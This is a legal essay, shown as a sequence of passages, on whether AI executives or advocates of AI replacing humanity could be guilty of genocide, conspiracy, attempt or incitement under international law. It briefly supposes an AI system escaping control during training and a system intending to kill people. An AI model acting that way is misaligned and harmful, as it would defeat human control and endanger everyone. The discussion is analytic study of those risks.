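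Three people who had worked at Anthropic went further in September 2026, in social media posts that Common Dreams quotes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that those who build the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. A few hours later Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of over 10 per cent made case A realistic, agreed with him and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, or something as bad, and that more senior employees are generally more worried.

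Hubinger's post is stronger evidence than Marks's because it is an admission of what he himself thinks. Marks was describing what other people think, and a court would want to hear that from the senior people themselves. But Hubinger's figure is for AI in general over ten years, not for Anthropic's next model.

Some people doubt that anyone in the industry believes the forecasts of extinction. A writer in Zeteo reports a common suspicion that the forecasts are meant to advertise how powerful the products are before stock market listings. If so, premise 2 fails for those who are bluffing, since a person who privately thinks her product is safe isn't even reckless about extinction. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and he had just given up his job, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

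If the speakers do mean what they say, their statements become evidence against intent, because they present extinction as something to avoid. The 2023 sentence calls for prevention. Amodei followed the September posts with an essay calling for a slower pace of development so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and Altman agreed, adding that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A prosecutor who uses these statements to prove that the men knew of the danger has to present them as sincere, so she can't easily ask the court to disbelieve the parts about wanting to prevent it.

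She could answer that what they say matters less than the fact that they keep building. The writer in Zeteo makes the moral version of this complaint, contrasting Hubinger, who stayed, with Coxon, who at least stopped. The criticism may well be fair, but a person who carries on despite a risk he regrets is a standard example of recklessness rather than intent. Even Coxon's accusation was of gambling, which implies that they don't want the bad outcome.

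### Ten per cent of eight billion

On the executive's own estimate, the expected loss of life from her work is 10 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive, or 800 million. That is about ten times the death toll of the Second World War. Anyone who judges conduct by its expected harm will find it hard to name a worse act, and it's reasonable to feel that some criminal law ought to apply.

But 800 million is an average, and she does not think that 800 million people will die. If her estimate is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that this catastrophe does not occur and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Courts have not put a percentage on virtual certainty, but 10 per cent would fall far short of it.

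Adding up the risks across the whole industry does not amount to certainty either. If five companies each ran a separate 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41 per cent (one minus 0.9 to the fifth power). It would take 44 such companies to pass 99 per cent, and each executive would still be answerable only for what she did and believed. She might also argue that her rivals would carry on without her. If her withdrawal cut the overall risk only from 10 per cent to 9, her own contribution would be one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. That is still an enormous expected harm, but a one-point contribution is even further from certainty than a 10 per cent risk.

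She can be compared with a man who wants to wipe out an ethnic group of one million people and releases a pathogen that has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. His expected death toll is 10,000, one eighty-thousandth of hers. Only he has special intent, so the law of genocide applies to him and not to her, even though her conduct is far more dangerous.

A higher probability estimate would not establish premise 3, because purpose doesn't depend on probability. Someone who shoots at a person to kill them has that purpose even if he is a bad shot and will probably miss. An executive who raised her estimate of the risk to 50 per cent while still hoping for the best would not have acquired a purpose to destroy. A very high estimate would matter only if knowledge could substitute for purpose.

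### Knowledge in place of purpose

Some scholars think that knowledge can satisfy the intent requirement. The American law professor Alexander Greenawalt made the best-known case for this in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, published in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1999. He was worried about subordinates, such as a soldier who kills on orders, knowing that the campaign is exterminating a people but not caring either way. That soldier may have no wish to destroy the group, and if the law requires such a purpose, he cannot be convicted of genocide as a principal. Greenawalt would convict a person who furthers a campaign against members of a protected group while knowing that the campaign's goal or manifest effect is to destroy the group, wholly or partly.

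The text gives this reading some support. Criminal lawyers often use "intent" to include results that a person is sure of, as the drafters of Article 30 did, so "intent to destroy" should arguably be read as broadly. The moral case is also strong. Suppose a mine owner poisons the only river that a small indigenous people drinks from, knowing that they will die out but wanting only the copper. It is hard to see why he deserves a milder label than someone who did the same thing out of hatred.

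The mine owner example supports the liability argument only because he knows that the people will die. Greenawalt's soldier knows this too, because the bodies are in front of him. If the mine owner instead thought there was a one in ten chance that the poison would reach the river, most people would call him monstrously reckless, but few would say that he knew he was destroying them.

Claus Kress, a German professor of criminal law, comes closer to what premise 3 needs. In a 2005 article on Darfur, he argued that an individual must know of a collective attack aimed at destroying at least part of a protected group. He thought *dolus eventualis* was enough with regard to whether the group will in fact be destroyed. So an attitude like the executive's has a place in his account, if she can be said to accept the outcome, but only after someone has launched an attack aimed at destroying the group.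 The AI industry is a collective of a sort, with shared investors and staff who move between companies, but its aim is to build and sell AI.

Kai Ambos, another German scholar, would divide defendants by rank. He thinks knowledge of the campaign can be enough for low-ranking participants, while those who plan and direct it must have the purpose of destroying the group. This makes sense for armies, where leaders make the plan and others carry it out. At AI companies, however, it would make the mental requirement easier to prove against junior engineers than against chief executives, which is roughly the opposite of what campaigners want.

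In *AI and Dolus Specialis*, a student post on AI weapons for the Fordham International Law Journal, Cameron Mukerjee argues that courts should move to the knowledge-based approach, because it is hard to see what people wanted when they used an algorithm to pick targets. He concedes that purpose remains the dominant test. He also keeps the bar high, since he has in mind people who use destructive systems while "substantially certain" that conditions destructive to the targeted group will result. That could describe a military commander, but not someone who thinks the destruction probably won't happen.

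### How judges infer intent

Judges usually have to infer special intent from conduct. The International Court of Justice set a demanding rule for doing so in its 2007 Bosnian judgment and applied it again in *Croatia v. Serbia* in 2015. Without proof of a general plan, a pattern of conduct does not show special intent unless that intent is the only inference a reasonable judge could draw from it.

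Croatia lost under this rule. The judges accepted that Serb forces had killed Croats in large numbers, but thought an aim of driving them out could explain the pattern. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the court found serious crimes on both sides and dismissed both Croatia's claim and Serbia's counterclaim for lack of special intent. Before the Myanmar ruling, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the court's rules of evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

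Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, separates three questions that people often confuse: how strong the proof must be, when judges may infer intent from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. A court could relax its answer to one without changing the others. This matters for AI because changing how judges infer an aim to destroy a group would not help a case against a developer who had no such aim.

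### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The International Court of Justice decided *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 19 November 2026, seven years after The Gambia brought the case. By nine votes to six, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in Rakhine State. No state had lost such a case before. The judges spent 96 paragraphs on genocidal intent. Kress sat as an ad hoc judge.

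About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine before the operations of August 2017. According to Aceris Law, the judges considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, which is a little over 1 per cent of that population. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. From these figures alone, one might suspect that the army meant to expel the Rohingya, the same conclusion reached about intent in the Croatian case. Myanmar's lawyers offered expulsion, collective punishment and counterinsurgency as alternative explanations.

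The majority rejected all three aims because they would not explain the details of the violence. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports that the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, listed the execution of men and boys, widespread sexual violence, attacks on children and babies, the methodical burning of villages and attacks on people as they fled. An army that only wants people to leave has little reason to attack them as they go. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* quotes him as saying that the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) adds that the judges weighed the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya and how systematic the campaign was.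 The context included years of discriminatory laws and a coordinated military network on Facebook that spread hatred.

The judges also clarified that special intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the perpetrator's only aim. An army can want both to defeat insurgents and to destroy the people they come from, so a military objective does not by itself rule out genocide, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains.

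This helps a defender of premise 3, because AI executives could not escape a charge merely by showing that they wanted to make money or cure cancer. Those aims might coexist with a worse one. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, proposes that courts test each alternative explanation by asking whether the evidence supports it and whether it excludes genocidal intent. An intent to expel a people, for example, can coexist with an intent to destroy them. In case A, the alternative explanation is that the executive wants to build a useful product and sell it. Her customers and accounts are strong evidence of that aim, and it comes close to excluding an intent to kill everyone, since her business needs living customers.

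Nothing in her conduct points to an intent to destroy a group, as the attacks on fleeing families did in Myanmar. A prosecutor would need to find conduct that haste, ambition and fear of competitors don't explain. Cutting a safety test short to beat a rival's launch is bad, but it fits those motives. Removing a safeguard that cost nothing and protected one ethnic group from the product would be harder to explain that way.

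The defender might also hope to use the court's treatment of missing evidence. Because Myanmar controlled much of the information and did not cooperate, the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", in the phrase Akin quotes. AI companies also hold most of the records that would show what they knew. But the judges did not reverse the burden of proof, and the case was against a state. An individual on trial at the ICC has a right to stay silent, and the judges there may not hold that silence against her.

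The six dissenters thought that the majority had failed to exclude reasonable alternatives and had weakened the test by piling up context. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, worry that the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If they're right, the law might drift further, perhaps towards punishing indifference. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic is more cautious in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He sees some substance in the dissenters' complaint, because the majority assessed the evidence much more flexibly than the court had in the past, but he finds only "a bit of interpretative loosening" in the definition of genocidal intent. In the second part of his analysis, he adds that the court still demands "fully conclusive" proof, which he regards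 as practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

His reading seems right to me where AI is concerned. The majority became more willing to find an aim behind a massacre, but it did not say that a state or a person could commit genocide without one.

### Which extinction scenarios involve an intent to kill

Case A is only one way AI might kill everyone, and in others somebody does mean to kill. Critch and Tsimerman, a computer scientist and a mathematician, sort the possibilities by whether there is an intent to kill and, if so, who holds it. They say their five categories cover every possible case. The last column below applies the Convention's test to each.

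| Who intends to kill | Scenario in Critch and Tsimerman | Intent to destroy a protected group? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and most people starve | No |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each other's border violations until the war kills almost everyone | Possible, if leaders meant to destroy an enemy nation |
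| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens and offers a vaccine as a bargaining chip | Doubtful, since it targets humans everywhere |
| Individuals | A small group with AI assistants wants humanity gone | Only if an aim to kill everyone counts as an aim against each group |
| AI systems | The system itself means to kill | Not on the part of any human |

Their idea of an intentional killing is broader than the Convention's. If someone means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result, they class the whole event as intentional, by analogy with the homicide rule that intent can transfer from one victim to another. That rule is sensible for murder, but it does not supply the special intent that genocide requires. A general who orders a strike on enemy soldiers intends to kill, but he may have no wish to destroy the enemy nation, and he does not acquire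 that intent because the war escalates beyond his control. In the drone scenario, the leaders even want to reverse the escalation at one point and find that they can't.

The scenario with individuals most plainly involves a human being who wants the result, and it is the closest to the advocate in case B. The executive's fears belong either in the first row, where nobody wants the deaths, or in the last, where only the system she failed to control pursues them. Article IV provides for the punishment of persons, not AI systems.

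## Conspiracy and attempt

Premise 4 is correct that Article III punishes steps taken before any killing. The difficulty with a charge of conspiracy or attempt is that the developers would have to have agreed to commit genocide or tried to commit it.

### What conspiracy requires

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) defined conspiracy to commit genocide as "an agreement between two or more persons to commit the crime of genocide" in its January 2000 judgment of Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory. The definition appears in the chapter *The Applicable Law*. The offence requires no preparation, but the people who agree must have special intent. The judges sentenced Musema to life in prison for genocide but acquitted him of conspiracy because the prosecutor had not proved it, according to the news report *Former Rwandan tea factory boss gets life sentence for genocide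 and rape*.

The drafters of 1948 chose this low threshold deliberately. The United Nations Secretariat had advised them that preventing genocide might mean punishing acts that are not themselves genocide, such as agreements to commit it. *Conspiracy to Commit Genocide and its Exclusion From the ICC Statute* (Song, 2014) quotes two reasons from a drafting committee, that genocide is very grave and that in practice it takes many people working together. A defender of the liability argument can fairly say that both reasons apply to superintelligence, which might kill everyone and takes large teams to build.

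The idea of conspiracy came from English and American law. France's delegate called it foreign to French law, and Venezuela's pointed out that the nearest Spanish word meant a plot against the government. Civil-law countries generally punish people merely for planning a crime only when the crime is among the gravest, such as a plot against the state. The judges in Musema's case nevertheless found the two traditions very similar. In both, the conspirators must share the goal of committing the crime.

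The judges also quoted, but did not adopt, a looser definition from the United Nations War Crimes Commission, which covered agreements "to achieve a lawful object by unlawful means". It would help a defender of premise 4, because curing disease is a lawful object and risking everyone's life might be an unlawful means. Even under this definition, though, the unlawful means would have to be genocide for the charge to be conspiracy to commit genocide.

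### A board approves a training run

Suppose the executive in case A asks the board to approve her next training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Her paper gives the cost, the number of chips, the model's expected abilities and her estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the model will kill everyone. The directors discuss the paper and vote to approve the run.

A prosecutor could easily prove that the directors agreed to build a system, since the company wrote the agreement down, but that is not an agreement to commit genocide. People who agree to commit genocide have failed if their victims survive, while the directors' plan succeeds if the company ends the year with a better product and nobody has died. The deaths described on page nine would mean that the plan had gone wrong.

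Foreseeing a side effect does not make it the object of an agreement. When the directors of a construction firm approve a long tunnel, they may know from experience that an accident will probably kill a worker. That knowledge ought to trouble them, but it does not mean they have agreed to kill a worker.

This reasoning has a limit. Two men who agree to blow up an airliner in flight to claim the insurance on its cargo have agreed to kill the passengers. They might be delighted to hear that everyone survived, but they can't realistically have the explosion without the deaths. Under English law, an agreement is a criminal conspiracy if carrying it out as intended would necessarily involve a crime. The executive's plan does not meet this test, because she intends a training run that kills nobody. Even the two men would not be guilty of conspiracy to commit genocide, because they don't care what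 nationality or religion the passengers are.

California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, requires an intent to kill for conspiracy to murder but not for murder itself. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for legal practitioners, recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. The state's supreme court said that knowingly endangering another person's life can count as the malice required for murder. If an AI system killed someone, a prosecutor might well cite that case against the company's executives. But in *People v. Swain* (1996), the same court held that nobody can conspire to commit this kind of murder.

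Investors are less directly involved. An investor who reads page nine and still funds the training run has joined, at most, the agreement to build the system. American prosecutors have struggled even with companies whose customers were breaking the law. In 2014 they charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute controlled substances, alleging that it had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes from this and other prosecutions that knowledge, even with indifference, is generally not enough.

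Some of the engineers who carry out the run may think extinction is far more likely than the executive does. An engineer who puts the chance at 50 per cent and still works on the model may be behaving terribly, but she and her colleagues have agreed only to build a model.

### Agreements that nobody wrote down

Conspirators rarely record their agreements, so judges let prosecutors prove an agreement indirectly. The leading case concerns three Rwandan media figures who spread hatred of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Ferdinand Nahimana helped found the radio station RTLM, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza was one of its directors and a leader of the extremist CDR party, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. The trial judges convicted all three of conspiracy in 2003, inferring an agreement from the men's contacts and the way their organisations worked together.

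In *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), the ICTR appeal judges accepted that an agreement can be tacit and that a court can infer it from "concerted or coordinated" action. Similar conduct is not enough, because people may react the same way to the same events without agreeing on anything, which the defence called "conscious parallelism". A conspiracy must also be the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole.

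The evidence against the three men was considerable. They met one another repeatedly. The newspaper owned shares in the radio station, and one man sat on the party's executive committee, the station's steering committee and the newspaper's editorial board. A cartoon on the newspaper's cover showed the three accused promoting the station as part of a common Hutu cause. The appeals judges agreed that all this was consistent with a plan to commit genocide. But they thought the men might have been cooperating to promote "Hutu power", or to spread ethnic hatred, without planning to destroy the Tutsi. They set aside the conspiracy convictions but left some convictions for other crimes in place.

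By 2007, the Rwanda tribunal had prosecuted 17 people for conspiracy to commit genocide, according to the Hirondelle news agency's *UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in 'Media Case'* (2007). Eleven had been acquitted of that charge, and only two convictions stood. If conspiracy was this hard to prove in Rwanda, where genocide undoubtedly occurred, it would be much harder to prove against a software company.

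Much of the similar behavior among AI companies looks like conscious parallelism, in which each company trains a larger model because it expects its rivals to do the same. Even if a court found a tacit agreement to race, a desire for profit would explain it at least as well as a desire to destroy anyone.

### Changing the facts until the charge works

If the risk given on page nine were 99 per cent, the directors would be more like the men with the bomb, and a court might find that they had agreed to kill. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that knowing a group will be destroyed is enough for genocidal intent, as Greenawalt argued, even without the purpose of destroying it, and that killing everyone counts as destroying each protected group.

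Suppose instead that, according to the minutes, two directors voted for the training run because they wanted humanity to end and thought the run might achieve this. Those two agreed to try to kill everyone, but it is doubtful whether they agreed to commit *genocide*, because of the rulings on "as such" and on the "non-Serbs". The other directors, who voted for the run because they expected a profit, are not part of the agreement. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so there would be none if only one director wanted humanity to end.

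If a company's directors agree to have a model design a pathogen to wipe out a particular ethnic group, those who share that aim are guilty of conspiracy to commit genocide. The crime is complete when they agree, even if no work has begun or the model proves unable to design the pathogen. Engineers who think they are working on a vaccine have not joined the conspiracy. If no minutes recorded the decision, a prosecutor might rely on an order for genetic data about the group, a laboratory with no customers, and the directors' messages to one another. The prosecutor would have to show that no innocent project or lesser crime could reasonably explain this evidence.

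The directors also could not avoid liability by showing that their contribution made little difference. Song notes that the ICTR's trial judges used conspiracy this way against Callixte Nzabonimana, a former Rwandan minister, though they found most of his acts insufficient to convict him of genocide itself.

### Conspiracy and the ICC

None of these directors could face a conspiracy charge at the ICC, because the Rome Statute leaves out conspiracy to commit genocide.

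The states that negotiated the statute considered including conspiracy. Song quotes a draft under which a person would be liable for agreeing with others to commit a crime once one of them had carried out an "overt act" towards it. The provision was in square brackets because the states had not settled it. Another bracketed passage required that someone also commit or attempt the crime, but AI campaigners find conspiracy attractive because it can apply before either happens. David Scheffer, the chief American negotiator, later explained that civil-law countries do not embrace conspiracy and want evidence that the defendant acted. The states settled for Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, but only if someone commits or attempts the crime.

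A prosecutor would therefore have to use a national court in a country that criminalizes conspiracy to commit genocide. The United States does, but Song found in 2014 that most countries with genocide laws had copied only the definition in Article II and left the rest to their ordinary criminal law.

There is also no precedent for using the charge as the drafters hoped. Song points out that the Yugoslav tribunal already existed when Bosnian Serb forces committed the Srebrenica massacre, and that nobody had used a conspiracy charge to prevent it.

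### Attempt

The Rome Statute does include attempt. Under Article 25(3)(f), a person is guilty of attempting a crime if she takes action that "commences its execution by means of a substantial step" but the crime does not occur because of circumstances independent of her intentions. This wording combines two tests meant to separate attempts from mere preparation. The French test is whether the person has begun to carry out the crime, and the American test is whether she has taken a substantial step towards it.

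A man who wants to poison a village's well is only preparing when he reads about poisons. If a guard stops him as he tips the bottle over the water, he has attempted the crime. Courts disagree about the stages in between, such as buying the poison or walking to the well with it.

By analogy, hiring researchers and buying chips look like preparation. Training is harder to classify. If a system might escape human control during training, starting the run could be the last thing any person has to do before the catastrophe. A court might well treat that as a substantial step if the accused started the run in order to kill people.

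The executive's better defence is that she did not start the training run in order to commit genocide. The phrase "independent of the person's intentions" describes an accused who intended the crime but was prevented from completing it. If the training run ends with everyone alive, her plans have not been frustrated, because that is the result she hoped for.

In common-law systems, attempt can even require a more culpable state of mind than the completed crime. The Pennsylvania boy who shot his friend in a game of Russian roulette was guilty of murder without intending to kill. If the gun had not gone off, he would not have been guilty of attempted murder under the usual American rule, which requires an intent to kill. German law is more favourable to the liability argument because it accepts *dolus eventualis* for attempted murder. But it does so because *dolus eventualis* is enough for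 murder itself, and genocide requires a special intent that *dolus eventualis* does not satisfy.

No international tribunal appears to have convicted anyone of attempted genocide. One likely reason is that the first killings in a plan to destroy a group already count as genocide. An attempt charge therefore matters mainly when a plan fails before harming anyone, for instance if police seize the directors' pathogen on its way to the target.

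### Joint criminal enterprise

Joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine developed by the Yugoslav tribunal, looks at first like a way around special intent. It makes the members of a group responsible for crimes that other members commit under a common plan. Its extended form also covers crimes outside the plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it and the accused willingly took that risk. The appeals judges who set this out in Duško Tadić's case in 1999 gave the example of a group that plans to force people of one ethnicity out of their town at gunpoint. If one member shoots someone dead, the others may be guilty of the killing even though they did not plan it.

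The judges later applied the extended form to genocide. In 2003, the trial judges in the case of Radoslav Brđanin, a leading Bosnian Serb politician, threw out the part of the genocide charge that relied on this doctrine, reasoning that foreseeability was incompatible with special intent. The appeals judges restored it the following year, according to the ICTY press release *Prosecutor v. Radoslav Brdjanin* (2004). The news agency SENSE reported that the appeals judges thought the trial judges had confused the mental state required for genocide with that required for other forms of responsibility. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting published an analysis titled *Genocide Without Intent*.

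A defender of this argument might say that if a person can be guilty of genocide because she foresaw it, so can the executive in case A. She has a common plan with her colleagues, foresees the deaths and takes the risk. Her estimate of 10 per cent might be high enough. In 2009, in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the tribunal's appeals judges said that the further crime need not be probable, as long as the possibility was substantial enough to be foreseeable.

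But she and her colleagues have not planned a crime. The doctrine requires a plan that amounts to or involves a crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as deportation or murder. Training a model is not such a crime, and neither is copying millions of books without permission, even if a national court held it illegal, because international tribunals do not try people for copyright infringement.

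Someone must also commit the further crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, considers proposals to use the extended form against developers of autonomous systems and finds them unpersuasive where a machine alone carries out the harmful conduct. A machine has no legal personality and cannot form the required intent, so there is no crime for the developers to share in. The doctrine therefore removes the need to prove the executive's own special intent only if some other person had it. It also cannot be used before a catastrophe, because it assigns responsibility for a crime that has already happened.

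The extended form has little support outside the tribunals that developed it. Judges at the Cambodian court decided in 2010 that it had no sound basis in customary law. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, in its *Interlocutory Decision on the Applicable Law* (2011), advised against using it for crimes of special intent. Antonio Cassese, who had been a judge in Tadić's appeal, presided over that decision. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine, and ICC judges use a different test for people who commit a crime together. Coco explains that their common plan must be "virtually certain" to result in a crime, so a plan with a 10 per cent risk would not meet the test.

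A court that accepted the extended form could apply it to a version of case C. Suppose a company's managers join a militia's plan to drive an ethnic minority out of a region, and supply a model that finds families in hiding. The managers want to expel the families, not kill them, but some of the militia's commanders then set out to exterminate them. The managers shared a plan to commit deportation, which is an international crime, and human beings with special intent committed the genocide that followed. The managers could be guilty of genocide if they foresaw that this might happen and went ahead anyway.

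## Incitement and the advocacy of human replacement

A person can commit incitement through words alone, without a partner or any step towards the killing, so it is the natural charge to try against the advocate in case B, who wants AI to replace humanity. Article III(c) of the Convention covers incitement. Article 25(3)(e) of the Rome Statute does too, so the ICC could prosecute it.

### What the offence requires

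Whether incitement is public depends mostly on the audience. *Public incitement*, a digest of rulings from the IRMCT, the body that took over the remaining work of the Rwanda and Yugoslav tribunals, quotes a 2014 appeal in which the judges considered where the person spoke and whether anyone had selected or limited the audience. A book on open sale or a lecture on YouTube is clearly public, but remarks to a few people may not be. In 2010 the ICTR's appeals judges overturned incitement convictions against Callixte Kalimanzira, an interior ministry official, that were based on what he had said to small groups at roadblocks.

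The requirement that incitement be "direct" is harder to apply. In April 1994 Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor, spoke to a crowd that had gathered around the body of a young militiaman. He urged them to unite and eliminate the accomplices of the Inkotanyi, a name for the mainly Tutsi rebel army. His judges found that the crowd understood this as a call to kill Tutsi, and that he knew they would. They held that direct incitement must specifically provoke someone to commit a crime, so a vague suggestion is not enough. But the call can be implicit if its intended listeners understand it immediately. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu*, the judges found him guilty on nine of fifteen counts, including incitement.

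Later judges have kept this test, as IRMCT's *Direct incitement* shows, and have added that they cannot convict if a message is still ambiguous after they consider its context.

The drafters chose to punish incitement even when nobody acts on it. In 1948 the United States moved to strike incitement from the Convention and lost by 27 votes to 16. Many delegations that voted against the motion said the Convention could not prevent genocide unless it punished incitement that had no result.

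However, the speaker must himself have special intent, meaning the intent to destroy the group. The Case Matrix Network, which runs a legal database, quotes the ICTR's ruling on this point in the case of Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian who broadcast on Rwandan radio. A presenter who stirs up a crowd to raise his ratings, without intending the group's destruction, has not committed this offence.

### Hatred without a call to act

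The ICTR had to distinguish incitement from hate speech in the case of three media figures, Nahimana, Barayagwiza and Ngeze. The trial judges described one article in Ngeze's newspaper as "brimming with ethnic hatred" but did not count it as direct incitement, because it did not call on readers to do anything. The Justice Initiative, which intervened in the appeal, argues on its page *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* that the trial judgment nevertheless blurred the distinction.

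The ICTR's appeals judges restated in 2007 that only a direct appeal to commit one of the acts in the definition of genocide counts as direct incitement, even though hate speech often comes first. They found that the radio station RTLM had stirred up ethnic hatred in the first months of 1994, but found no proof that it had directly incited genocide before 6 April, when the president's plane came down and the mass killing began. Nahimana's incitement conviction survived because some of the later broadcasts did qualify, and Ngeze's survived because of articles he published in 1994. Barayagwiza's did not survive. For the convictions that remained, the judges sentenced the three men to between 30 and 35 years in prison.

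In explaining the line, the judges looked at how the Convention was drafted. The first draft, by experts working for the UN Secretary-General, had a separate article against propaganda that tended to make genocide appear "necessary, legitimate or excusable". If replacing humanity were genocide, that article would cover much of what the advocate in case B says. The negotiators dropped the article and later rejected a Soviet attempt to bring back something similar.

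A call to kill does not have to be in the imperative. Barayagwiza objected that a witness had heard him say "we shall exterminate them", not "let's exterminate them", and that the future tense made the statement conditional on other events. The tribunal's translators checked the Kinyarwanda and confirmed his account of the witness's words. But the judges thought that all the expressions were about extermination, "whether future or conditional", and treated them as evidence of his special intent. A statement in the future tense is therefore not automatically a harmless forecast, at least when the "we" in it could carry out the killing.

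In 2005, Canada's Supreme Court ruled on a less literal speech. Léon Mugesera, a politician in Rwanda's ruling party, had told a party meeting in November 1992 that he once informed a Tutsi man that his home was in Ethiopia and that "we will send you by the Nyabarongo so you can get there quickly". Mugesera claimed that he had meant a peaceful return, like that of the Ethiopian Jews who moved to Israel. But boats cannot navigate the Nyabarongo River, and killers had thrown Tutsi bodies into it in earlier massacres. The judges held that his audience would have understood him clearly and that he had incited genocide.

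This was a deportation case, so the government only had to prove incitement on the balance of probabilities. Even so, the judges wrote that "innuendo and obscure language do not suffice". They also said that Mugesera would have lacked the necessary intent if he had wanted to destroy only his political opponents.

### What advocates of replacement have written

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wants international law to recognise omnicide, uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. In a 2025 account of such views, Torres finds that almost nobody who holds them wants to kill people. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people choose to stop having children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the motto "May we live long and die out". One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front,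 a radical environmental group with no interest in AI, which calls humanity a cancer and urges a small band of people to kill everyone by releasing several engineered pathogens in waves.

Torres would also apply the label to some transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species, and to some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Many of them would reject the label. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, AI could replace *Homo sapiens* without humanity going extinct.

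Torres is a critic of these advocates and should be read as one. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece evidently by Torres, says a sane society would put the chief executives of AI companies on trial. It also criticizes the investor Peter Thiel for pausing when an interviewer asked whether the human species should persist, though Thiel went on to answer yes. The advocates' own texts are better evidence, and they differ a good deal from one another.

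Some of these texts are mainly predictions. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Others welcome a gradual and more or less voluntary handover. Moravec later wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that we should not resist succession but "embrace and prepare for it". The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that people should "engineer our extinction" to leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. His argument depends on the harm to existing people being comparatively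 small, so it would not support a massacre.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis comes closer to indifference. He has predicted a war over superintelligent machines that would kill billions, and has written that the prospect of building godlike creatures motivates him to continue "despite the possible horrible negative consequences". He doesn't ask anyone to cause those consequences.

No prominent advocate of replacement by AI appears to have publicly called for people to be killed, so the table uses the Gaia Liberation Front as the example of that position. It also includes an ordinary call to genocide for comparison. The table omits the requirement that incitement be public because all of these statements meet it.

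| Position | A direct call to commit genocidal acts? | Special intent against a protected group? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that AI will replace humanity | No | No |
| Welcoming a gradual, voluntary replacement | No | No |
| Not caring whether humanity survives | No | No |
| Calling for everyone to be killed | Yes | Doubtful, because the target is a species |
| Calling for an ethnic group to be killed | Yes | Yes |

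### Why praising an outcome is not enough

Mugesera's listeners knew what he wanted them to do and to whom. An engineer who heard Sutton's talk might continue working on reinforcement learning, turn to philosophy, or do nothing in response. Sutton does not ask anyone to kill, and a listener who attacked people after hearing the talk would have badly misunderstood it.

Article III(c) does not require the genocide to be imminent, but a distant outcome also makes incitement harder to prove. When a speaker praises something that might happen in fifty years, by means nobody has invented, it is difficult to identify an act he is urging anyone to commit now.

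A prosecutor might argue that texts welcoming human replacement are coded calls for killing, which is how the judges read Akayesu's references to "accomplices". That reading worked in Rwanda because the audience had learned from massacres what the words meant. Advocates of replacement have no such history with their audiences, and a book-length argument is unlikely to be a disguised order.

The word "voluntary" also matters legally, because one of the five genocidal acts is imposing measures to prevent births within a group. People who choose not to have children have had nothing imposed on them, so Benatar is not calling for that act. A speaker who demanded that governments forcibly sterilise everyone would be, but to incite genocide he would still have to be targeting a protected group.

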